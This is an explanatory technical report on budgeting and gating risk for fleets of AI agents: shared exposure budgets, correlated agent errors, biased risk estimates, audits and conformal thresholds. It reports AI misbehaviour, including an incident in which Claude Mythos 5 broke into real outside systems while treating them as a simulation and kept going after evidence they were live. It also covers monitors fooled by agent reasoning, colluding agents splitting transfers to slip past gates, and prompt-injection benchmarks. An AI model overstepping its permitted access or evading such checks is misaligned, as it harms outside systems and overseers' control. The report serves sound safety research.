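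Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took effect, for example because the connection dropped just after an agent sent an order. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that budgets agents' computing resources, releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started, and deducts the maximum if that is uncertain. *Budgeted Admission from Timestamped Capacity Records in Shared Clusters* (2026) proves that a similar rule works for jobs on shared computers. If the controller counts every unresolved case as a failure, failures stay within their limit even when results arrive late, out of order or never, as long as the reported results are true. With a limit of 10, for instance, 6 known failures and 3 unresolved cases leave room for one more job.

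### The purchasing simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared the shared budget with separate gates in a simulation with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 50 |
| Length of a run | 1,000 time steps |
| Chance that an agent proposes an order in one time step | 0.05%, rising to 5% for 50 time steps after the price alert |
| Order value | Varies, with a median of about $15,000 |
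| Share of the value recovered | Varies, with an average of 75% |
| Limit on exposure, and shared budget | $250,000 |
| Charge | 52% of the order's value |
| Rules for separate gates | $50,000 cap per order and a limit on how often each agent orders |

At these rates, the fifty agents propose about 24 orders in the calm periods and 125 in the short burst after the alert. In 300 runs of the simulation with separate gates, exposure exceeded the limit every time and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the limit in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%.

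They then changed the number of agents and kept the limit at $250,000.

| Agents | Average exposure with separate gates | With the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The figure of 48 is less surprising than it looks, because twenty times as many agents create twenty times as much exposure, and a company that large might tolerate a larger loss. The result for fifty agents is more useful because its limit and number of agents were chosen to fit each other.

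The 0.48 also follows from the settings. The system deducts 52 cents for every dollar ordered, but the company loses only 25 cents on average, and 25 ÷ 52 is 0.48. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler derived the charges from the same distribution that generated the losses, rather than learning them from data, and they tested the system only in simulation. The 300 runs therefore show that the accounting works when the charges are accurate, but they provide no evidence that anyone can estimate the charges accurately.

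A simpler control would be a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once losses reach the limit. In the simulation, it held exposure to 1.03 times the limit when losses were reported immediately. When they were reported 50 time steps late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as much as with separate gates, because the burst was over by then. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank of England is studying whether trading agents could all react alike, and whether circuit breakers or kill switches should halt trading if they do.

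The shared budget also limits what attackers can take by splitting a payment. Colluding agents moved $1.5 million past the separate gates in small transfers, which pushed exposure to 3.9 times the limit. Under the shared budget they moved $459,000, however finely they split the transfers. But the charges for those transfers came to about $239,000, which used up nearly the whole day's budget and left almost nothing for honest agents.

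### The work a shared budget blocks

With a $250,000 budget, all the routine orders before the burst went through, but only 14% of the burst orders did. With half that budget, 93% of the routine orders still went through. The limit therefore mostly blocks orders during and after the burst, since agents can't place even ordinary orders until the budget renews. The simulation counts the orders that went through but doesn't estimate earnings, so it can't show whether the blocked purchases were worth more than the losses they might have caused. It also leaves out refunds of charges after a successful recovery, which would free some of the budget for more orders.

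A larger budget helps with the burst but brings back the risk. Runs became more likely to exceed the exposure limit once the budget was more than 1.5 times that limit, and 33% of runs exceeded it when the budget was twice the limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested ways to share the budget more fairly or make it last longer.

| Change | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each agent at 5% of the budget | Colluding agents split a large transfer | They move $200,000 instead of $459,000 |
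| Give a workflow a sub-budget of 60% | One workflow overspends | Another workflow completes 89% of its work instead of 48% |
| Let a human approve up to 50 extra actions | The burst has used up the budget | 93% of later work goes through, with $75,000 more exposure |
| Renew the budget at regular intervals | Agents spread a series of actions over three periods | 72% of the series goes through |

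Human approval looks especially effective partly because a run counted as a failure only if unapproved exposure went over the limit, so approved orders couldn't cause a failure. In this case the total would usually have been safe anyway, since adding $75,000 to the average $120,000 still leaves it below $250,000. The simulation doesn't model whether a person could review fifty more actions carefully.

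Renewing the budget regularly makes the opposite tradeoff, since ordinary work can resume but patient attackers can wait for each new budget. A single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the limit, either stopped nearly everything or made no difference. Unlike price-based methods for dividing a risk limit, none of these rules ranks orders by value.

### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler next introduced errors into the charges.

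| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Every charge is half what it should be | Exposure exceeds the limit in 32% of runs |
| Every charge is four times what it should be | Only 5% of the proposed value goes through |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | They move $1.0 million, and exposure exceeds the limit in 77% of runs |
| The alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | Exposure exceeds the limit in 59% of runs |
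| The same, with higher charges from 5 time steps into the burst | 39% of runs |
| The same, with higher charges from 10 time steps into the burst | No better than leaving the charges alone |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget, and the two tests gave similar results (32% and 33%). In both, using the full budget leads to average losses of 0.96 times the limit, so ordinary bad luck is enough to push losses over the limit.

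Undercharging goes unnoticed at first, because the ledger still shows a balance within the budget. The company finds out when it tries to get its money back, which may be weeks later. Overcharging shows up the same day, because agents that should be buying can't. This is a reason to err on the high side, but only up to a point. The fourfold charge deducted more than twice an order's full value, which is more than the order could lose in this simulation.

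To prevent false labels, the software assigns action types itself, using evidence such as the tool's identity and the request it sends. The labels can still be wrong if whoever maintains the list of types makes a mistake. For example, if that person lists a final transfer as a refundable payment, attackers get the false label without having to lie.

The fall in recovery is the most serious of these errors, because every charge was correct for an ordinary day. Normally, poor recovery on some orders is offset by good recovery on others. After the alert, recovery is poor on all of them, perhaps because fifty agents are trying to cancel with the same few suppliers. A $15,000 order then loses $11,250 on average, but the system still deducts only $7,800 from the budget. If such orders used the whole budget, losses would average 1.44 times the limit. Routine orders placed earlier in the day lower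 that average, so average losses exceed the limit only when burst orders take more than about 54% of the budget.

Raising the charges during the burst does little good because the budget has often run out by the time a detector recognises it. The fifty agents propose 2.5 orders per time step after the alert. At $15,000 each, the charges come to about $19,500 per time step, which would fill an empty ledger in 13 time steps and a half-full one in 6 or 7.

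### How alike agents act

The argument for a shared budget depends on agents doing the same thing at the same time. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection. For 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three attempts, they treated the attempts as a group of agents facing the same situation. Which outside action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended on the task far more than chance could explain. This is to be expected, since most agents that receive a valid refund request will issue a refund.

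The AgentDojo runs are closer to the purchasing example because the agents were working on different tasks when they met the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84% of the agents took the same outside action, and the lowest share was 48%. This is good evidence that one message can influence many agents at once. It doesn't show that losses also become harder to recover when that happens, which was the assumption behind the 59% failure rate.

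Agents can also make the same mistakes because they run on the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be right and wrong together. Ten forecasters as correlated as models from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2. Mixing models therefore helps, but ten agents still fall far short of ten independent ones.

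It may help less as models improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's order that a gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more alike these remainders were, while having the same developer made no significant difference. If *N* agents' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

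(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In their data ρσ² was about half of σ², so fifty such agents would still have 49% of a single agent's variance, compared with 2% if they were independent.

Agents acting alike isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, adding language-model traders brought prices closer to the true value when their information was accurate. But when they all read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

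A pricing service could take this into account by raising the charge for each further order that responds to the same trigger. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe such charges as the main unsolved problem, since the service would have to recognise the trigger before most of the orders went through. A cruder option for the purchasing company is to always charge every order its full value. Losses then can't exceed the budget however badly recovery goes, provided no order can lose more than it was charged.

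Charging full value for every order would block few of this company's routine orders on ordinary days. Raising the charge from 52% to 100% is nearly the same as halving the budget, and half the budget still let through 93% of routine orders before the burst. Full charges would be more restrictive in a business where some actions are nearly free to undo. In a test with a mixture of refundable and final orders, setting the charge by order type let through 1.8 times as much value as charging full value for everything. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the order types became more alike.

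## How errors in risk estimates distort the budgets

An allocator uses risk estimates to set charges, choose between actions, divide limits and decide what to check. If errors in the estimates make the charges too low, a fleet of agents can overrun a shared budget. Each of the other uses can also make an error larger or harder to notice. Made-up figures, mostly from the shop example, illustrate the size of these effects.

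### Choosing the action that looks safest

Suppose an agent has ten options for doing a job, each with a true expected loss of $100. Its world model's estimates of these losses are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $30. If the agent picks the option with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $54. It would average about $75 with three options and $39 with thirty.

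Picking the action with the lowest estimate introduces a bias here even though the world model is unbiased, because the lowest estimate usually understates the risk by a large amount. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the best-looking option should expect to be disappointed. For an action budget, this means an overrun. At an average charge of $54, a budget of $1,000 covers 18 or 19 actions, whose total true expected loss is around $1,850.

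The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced an earlier figure of 0.22 with 0.54.

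The problem gets worse when the agent understands some options better than others. Suppose it knows that one action has an expected loss of $80, while nine others each have a true expected loss of $100, which it estimates with the same noise as before. About 93% of the time, at least one of the nine will appear to have an expected loss below $80, so the agent will choose a worse action that it knows less about.

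Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, observed the effect in simulated robots. A control model proposed several short movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted the result of each. One selection rule took the movement that made the most progress among those the simulator rated safe. When the predicted positions of objects were off by about 10 cm, this rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates per decision, and 161 times over the same set of decisions with 75 candidates. No rule based on the same predictions can exclude these movements, because the simulator rates them safe.

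More candidates still helped on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from 1 candidate to 75 lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate simulator lowered it to 4.5%. An operator who gives the planner more computation without improving the risk estimates may therefore get only a fraction of the possible safety benefit.

The same bias can build up while an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent often estimates the cost of a situation from the next step with the lowest estimated cost. Noise tends to make that estimate too low, and the error carries over into the estimate for the preceding situation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared two standard methods' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 runs and found them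 consistently too low in several simulated environments. The low estimates made dangerous situations look safe, and Gao and colleagues give this as a main reason why such agents break their cost limits during training.

### Putting the most risk where the estimate is worst

An allocator can also enlarge an error in a risk estimate when it divides a limit among activities. Suppose the shop divides its 1% allowance among emails, refunds and database changes, and the value of each activity rises with the square root of its share. Suppose also that database changes are five times as risky as forecast. The table compares equal shares with the best division under each estimate.

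| Division | Database share | Total risk if the forecast is right | Total risk if database risk is five times higher | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.333% | 1.0% | 2.3% | $3,464 |
| Best under the forecast | 0.643% | 1.0% | 3.6% | $3,742 |
| Best under the fivefold estimate | 0.053% | 0.8% | 1.0% | $2,608 |

Compared with equal shares, optimising the shares under the wrong forecast adds $278 of value and raises the risk of failure by 1.24 percentage points. If a failure costs $40,000, the extra risk adds $495 to the expected loss, so the shop is worse off overall.

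When the forecast of a subsystem's risk is too low, the subsystem seems to produce more value per unit of risk, so the allocator gives it a larger share. The optimised division therefore tends to favour subsystems whose risk is underestimated, which is why the error here falls on the largest share. If the error had been in the forecast for emails instead, the optimised division would have been safer than equal shares, with a total risk of 1.3% rather than 2.3%.

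### When one estimate sets both budgets

The shop uses the same forecast to decide whether to buy the $5 check and how much to charge for the database change, so one error can disable both safeguards. Suppose the forecast puts the chance of failure at 0.01% when it is really 2%. The check then appears to cost more than it would save, so the allocator skips it. The charge, based on 95% expected shortfall, falls from $16,000 to $80, so the gate lets the change run. With the right estimate, the allocator would have bought the check, and the gate would have refused the change without it.

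A $2,000 budget now covers 25 of these changes a day, with a true expected loss of $20,000, ten times the budget.

Skipping the check saves the shop only $1.40 on average if the true risk is 0.01%, as forecast, but costs it $715 on average if the true risk is 2%. Skipping therefore saves money overall only if fewer than about one in 500 of the shop's 0.01% ratings are this wrong. Coding agents are overconfident about their own repairs, so a shop shouldn't assume that its forecaster is that reliable.

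### Errors that never get corrected

Records of past outcomes could expose a bad forecast, but the forecast also affects which outcomes are recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with a company that makes small loans. The company learns whether applicants repay only if its loan officers approve them. It can therefore check whether a new model would have been right to reject one of those borrowers, but not whether the model would have been right to approve someone the officers turned away.

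Overestimates of risk can last indefinitely because the agent never sees the results of actions it declines. Suppose a type of database change fails 0.1% of the time, but the forecast is 15%. The agent declines the change without running the check, so the shop gives up about $490 per change and gets no result that could correct the forecast. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes such a gate as censoring its own training data.

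Retraining on the approved cases doesn't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which, once a model is in use, the decision-maker sees only cases that turn out well. Each round of retraining then uses more of these favourable cases.

Underestimates produce evidence of the error because the actions run, but that evidence can be expensive. At a true failure rate of 2%, the first failure comes after 50 changes on average and costs $40,000. If the shop checks every change, the first failure comes just as soon, but the checks up to that point cost $250 in total, and the shop has a 90% chance of catching the failure. To learn from a failure, the shop also has to notice it and trace it to the right change. If a change corrupts a few hundred addresses and nobody complains for a month, the shop may log it as a success.

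### When every forecast rests on one false belief

The errors so far each concern one action or one subsystem, but a false belief about the agent's situation can affect every forecast at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to it. These models weren't running a risk allocator, but the incidents show how one wrong belief can persist through a long series of decisions.

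In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received to separate copies, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

An agent that wrongly believes it is working on a test copy of a database will forecast no exposure for any change. The allocator then assigns no checks and the gate deducts nothing, even if the world model accurately predicts what each change will do to the table.

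A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's belief. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. But the reasoning can also help a monitor. In another incident, Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and act on the higher score, but this would double the cost and produce more false alarms.

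Better evidence alone might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them. It dropped its original route only after an explicit message that the system was live. Anthropic attributes the incident to recklessness as well as biased reasoning. In simulated versions of the test, newer models caused severe harm in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

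A budgeting system can treat every system as live unless trusted code confirms that it is a copy, rather than rely on the agent's belief. This takes one check for the whole job and corrects every charge that depends on whether the system is live.

### What overestimates cost

Overestimating risk wastes money and work, and it can make an agent less safe. Suppose the shop estimates the risk of every database change at 20% instead of 2%. Neither the changes nor the checks then seem worthwhile, so the shop forgoes $405 on each change.

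False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If the forecaster flags 100 of the shop's 1,000 changes, including all 20 bad ones, a reviewer with time to check 100 will see every bad change. If it flags 400, including the same 20, that reviewer will see only 5 of the bad ones on average, unless the scores also indicate which to check first.

When an allocator divides a limit among different kinds of work, overestimating the risk of one kind leaves it with too little. If the allocator uses the fivefold estimate and it is wrong, database changes get almost none of the allowance, total value falls by 30%, and a fifth of the allowance goes unused (last row of the earlier table).

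Operators may also turn off a safeguard that raises too many alarms. Anthropic found that its classifiers for cyber misuse would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. The classifiers weren't running because Anthropic leaves them off in security tests, where they flag too much of the intended work.

Blocking more of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily increase the number of tasks it finishes safely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the gap between the two a "verifier tax". It cites a benchmark where the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while meeting all the safety constraints, although that benchmark didn't test a gate.

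The weight an agent gives to cost can require precise tuning. In a small simulated problem in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent ignored its cost limit when the weight was 1.9 and was too cautious when it was 2.1.

### Shrinking estimates and adding margins

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. For normally distributed errors, the formula, which *SAGE* (2026) applies to choosing among prompts, is

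adjusted estimate = μ + *b* × (estimate − μ), where *b* = τ² ÷ (τ² + *s*²)

Here μ is the average across all options, τ is how much their true values vary, and *s* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves toward the average.

Suppose the average expected loss is $100 and true losses vary by about $10. Shrinking noisier estimates further toward the average changes an estimate of $55 with an error of $30 to $95.50, and an estimate of $80 with an error of $3 to about $82. The agent now picks the second action instead of the first, because its estimated loss is lower. If all the estimates were equally noisy, shrinking wouldn't change their order, but it would still correct the amount charged to the budget.

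The weak point is the choice of μ and τ. Commenters on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that it often isn't obvious what prior to use. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that its method had less bias than existing methods in simulations and real-world evaluations at Meta, even when the data substantially violated the method's assumptions. The shop has less data, since a log with 20 failures gives a rough overall average but little information about how risk varies between types of change.

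Shrinking also lowers high estimates. If the forecaster has correctly spotted an unusually dangerous change, moving its estimate towards 2% weakens the warning. A cautious team could adjust estimates only upwards and accept that it will sometimes overstate the risk. An allocator also has to both pick the best option and estimate the value of the option it picks, and according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on which of these it is for.

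Another approach is to count an upper bound on the estimated cost against the budget, instead of the average estimate. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) train several cost estimators and use the spread of their estimates to set the bound. The second paper adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, and notes that this leaves the agent fewer permitted policies.

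Four of the shop's models predict no risk of failure for the database change, and the fifth predicts 10%. The average is 2% and the standard deviation is 4%, so adding one standard deviation as a margin gives 6%. This raises the charge after the $5 check from $1,600 to $4,800, so the change no longer fits a $2,000 budget. If all five models had predicted 2%, the charge would have stayed at $1,600. The margin therefore blocks work when the models' predictions differ, but it adds nothing when they all have the same error.

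The margin also has to grow with the number of actions. In the example with ten actions, adding one standard deviation raises the average winning estimate from $54 to $84, still short of $100. Reaching $100 takes about 1.5 standard deviations with ten actions and about two with thirty.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong estimate

Robust optimisation looks for a division that keeps risk within the 1% limit under every model on a list. If one of the shop's models gives the original forecast and another gives the fivefold estimate, the best such division is the last row of the earlier table. It produces $2,608, which is 30% less than the shop could earn if the original forecast is right. The shop would choose the same division if it used only the fivefold estimate. The method is more useful when each model is pessimistic about a different subsystem, but it doesn't protect against an error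 that none of the models predicts.

Limiting the shares sacrifices less value. If emails must get at least 0.2% of the allowance, total value falls by 2%, and the risk under the fivefold error falls from 3.6% to 3.2%. If database changes can get at most 0.4%, value falls by 3% and the risk falls to 2.6%. Neither limit brings the risk back down to 1%, but both reduce it without requiring anyone to know which estimate is wrong.

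Reserving a minimum share of computation for checking also produces evidence about actions that were forecast to be safe. Choosing which of these actions to check is like choosing which tax returns to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits suspicious returns to recover money, but it also has to estimate how much tax people underpay overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used records of random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit.

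| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Random draws weighted towards risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

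Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut the error by more than half but found 5% less tax, a difference that could be noise. The weighted method recorded each return's chance of selection and corrected for it, so its estimates had almost no error on average, but individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31%. Random audits also burden people who have paid what they owe.

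*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) trained its models on 71,900 random IRS audits rather than 791,900 targeted ones, to avoid selection bias.

For an agent, an audit could mean checking a change that the allocator would have let through unchecked, or trying a refused change on a copy of the data. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* requires that the audit rate not depend on the risk scores, but doesn't specify how high the rate must be. Without audits, the shop can only set bounds on how many of the changes it didn't observe would have failed. If a new forecaster would approve 50 changes that the old gate refused, the shop knows only that between 0 and 50 of them would have failed.

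A low audit rate reveals underestimated risk too slowly when failures are expensive. Suppose the shop audits 5% of 1,000 changes whose forecast risk is 0.01% but whose true risk is 2%. The 50 audits cost $250 and have a 60% chance of catching at least one failure. About 19 of the other 950 changes fail, at a cost of $760,000. Random audits are better suited to frequent actions with small losses, or to failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

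### Using separate estimators

A second estimator can remove the selection bias without a margin. If one estimator picks the action it rates lowest of the ten and another with independent errors sets the charge, the charge averages the correct $100. Double Q-learning uses this idea in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues note that it works less well in systems that change slowly, because the two estimates stay close together. If the two estimators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the charge averages $77, so half the bias remains.

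Using separate forecasters also makes it less likely that both budgets fail on the same change. Suppose one forecaster decides whether to run the check, another sets the charge, and each misses 5% of dangerous changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same change only 0.25% of the time. The gate refuses the unchecked change if only the first forecaster is wrong, and the check still catches 90% of failures if only the second is. The benefit will be smaller for forecasters built on similar language models, since they often make the same mistakes.

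Giving the second forecaster different information may make its errors more independent of the first's. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested a separate verifier that judged an abstract description of the agent's proposed action. The verifier made agents significantly safer without making them less helpful, but it required extra computation.

The shop's $5 trial run doesn't depend on the forecast, so the shop should run it before every database change that could lose $40,000.

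## Setting thresholds from past outcomes

An operator can also limit harm without correcting the risk estimates. Conformal risk control uses the outcomes of past cases to set the highest risk score the gate lets through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that a threshold chosen this way keeps harm at or below a target on average, however poorly calibrated the scores are. DreamGuard's thresholds also come from past runs, but they limit false alarms on safe runs rather than harm.

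### From past episodes to a threshold

Suppose the shop has records of 492 episodes. An episode is one complete run of the agent, and these ran without a gate. The shop knows the risk score of every action and when any harm occurred. A gate would have stopped each episode before the first action that scored above its threshold, so the shop can replay the records at any threshold and count the episodes in which harm would still have happened. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

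(1 + harmful episodes) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

where *n* is the number of past episodes. With a 1% target, three harmful episodes are acceptable, because 4 ÷ 493 is 0.81%. Four are too many, because 5 ÷ 493 is 1.01%.

The extra 1 on each side of the division stands for the next episode, which the rule assumes will be harmful. Suppose someone knew how the next episode would turn out, added it to the other 492, and picked the highest threshold at which at most four of the 493 are harmful. If the next episode is equally likely to be any of the 493, its chance of harm at that threshold is at most 4 in 493. Because the shop assumes the next episode is harmful, its threshold is never higher than that person's. Lowering the threshold never adds harm, so the same limit applies to the shop.

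The argument requires past and future episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent episodes from one unchanging process meet this condition, no matter how the actions within an episode depend on each other.

It also requires that harm never fall as the threshold rises. If the shop gave the agent credit for repairing damage later in an episode, a higher threshold might let the agent reach the repair and so reduce the harm, which would break this condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to √(log *m* ÷ *n*), where *m* is the number of thresholds to choose from and *n* is the number of episodes. With 102 thresholds and 492 episodes, that expression is about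 0.1, which is too large to give much assurance when the target is 1%.

The number of past episodes limits how low a target can be met, even if none of them was harmful. With 492 harmless episodes, the formula gives 1 ÷ 493, or 0.2%, so no threshold can meet a 0.1% target. Meeting that target takes at least 999 episodes, and a target of one in a million takes at least 999,999. An agent that runs 100 episodes a day would need 27 years to produce that many, and it would almost certainly change in that time. Until there are enough episodes, the only gate sure to meet the target is one that stops everything.

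The same limit applies to losses measured in money, because the general formula adds the largest possible loss instead of 1. If an episode can lose up to $40,000, the lowest target that 492 episodes without any loss can support is about $81 per episode. If it can lose up to $40 million, the lowest target is about $81,000. The method therefore suits frequent harms of limited size, and a principal who fears a rare catastrophe has to prevent it some other way.

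### What "on average" promises

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average is taken over both the calibration data (the past cases that set the threshold) and the next case. The shop has only one log, and if it contains unusually few harmful episodes, the threshold will be too high. The guarantee allows for this because other possible logs would have made the threshold too low.

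In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, a model marked polyps in medical images, and the target was to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's area on average. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on 1,000 images and testing it on 781 others. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%.

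A principal may want to be confident in the threshold it sets from its one log. With three harmful episodes in 492, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6% at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the shop could accept only one harmful episode in 492. Even at a true rate of 0.8% and 100 episodes a day, about one day in five would have two or more harmful episodes. Chen's budget theorem requires all its bounds to hold together with high probability, so a threshold that is right only on average isn't enough.

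### Harmful actions and harmful episodes

The guarantee covers only the loss that the designer chose to count. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that operate a phone, counts single actions. A model scores each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the gate runs those that score at or below the threshold. Another model handles the rest by asking the user, telling the agent to reconsider, or aborting.

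Feng and colleagues tested a calibrated threshold with a 5% target on 1,075 actions. It let 90.0% of them run, and 2.4% of the 1,075 were harmful actions that ran. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, those figures were 89.0% and 1.9%, so calibration let slightly more actions run, including more harmful ones. They call the 1,075 actions both a holdout set and a calibration pool, so they may have tested the threshold on the same data they used to set it.

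They also describe a 1% target as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If a gate blocked 90% of proposals, up to 10% of the executed actions could be harmful and the system would still meet the 1% target.

CORA's guarantee doesn't cover the 150 harmful phone tasks that people wrote separately from its calibration data, and its results on them were mixed. With CORA, 79.8% of the agent's steps ran, compared with 44.4% without it, but harmful executed steps rose from 3.6% to 4.4% of the total. The paper calls the share of steps that ran a "goal achievement rate", although it doesn't measure whether tasks succeeded.

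Many episodes can be harmful even when few actions are. Suppose every episode has 100 actions, and one episode in five includes a single leak. Only 0.2% of actions are harmful, so the agent would meet a 1% target for harmful actions despite leaking in 20% of episodes.

In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. They recorded 984 episodes with each of two 14-billion-parameter models and randomly split each set 200 times into calibration and test halves of 492. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3's were harmful. The table shows the results when the target applied to the harmful share of each episode's actions.

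| Model | Target for actions | Harmful share of actions | Harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% |

The action rate met its target every time, but in three of the four rows the share of harmful episodes was the same as with no gate.

Yu and colleagues' alternative, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), applies the target to whole episodes. It keeps a ledger of harmful events, such as leaks and payments that an attacker requested, and counts an episode as harmful if any of these events happened before the gate stopped the episode, even if the harm was later repaired. The ledger includes only the events its rules describe, and nobody has independently checked it for errors.

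G-CARB uses the same ledger but changes what the scorer reads. For an outgoing action, such as an email, it looks for a chain of shared identifiers or copied text that leads back to private data. If it finds one, the scorer reads only the records in that chain. This roughly halved the number of records at targets of 5% and 10%. At the 5% target, Qwen2.5's task completion rate was 10 percentage points higher than when the scorer read the whole history.

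But the chain wasn't what helped. A version that kept the same number of records at random did about as well, with these results:

| Model | Target for episodes | Harmful episodes | Episodes stopped | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
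| Qwen3 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the tie to their scorer, which adds points for any private record or planted instruction it reads, even if the record is unrelated to the proposed action. Dropping records at random therefore also prevents false alarms. The chain mattered in a test they built from 80 leaks and 240 harmless lookalikes. Every gate stopped all the leaks, but G-CARB stopped none of the lookalikes, while the gate with the whole history stopped a third of them and the random version stopped two thirds.

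### A separate limit for each kind of field

Averaging can also hide harm inside a single action. In a payment request, an attacker's text may safely influence any message but should never set the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sorts such fields by role and gives each role its own threshold and target.

In their data, about 12% of fields name a target, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit across all fields could therefore let attackers set about 8% of the target fields, if all the harm were in those fields. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a gate with a single 10% limit kept the overall rate at 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

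Each role then needs enough past cases. The calibration sets contained 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% target, but at most 22 credentials, such as passwords. With so few credentials, Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers the pool as a whole, so the rate for credentials could again be high even when the guarantee holds.

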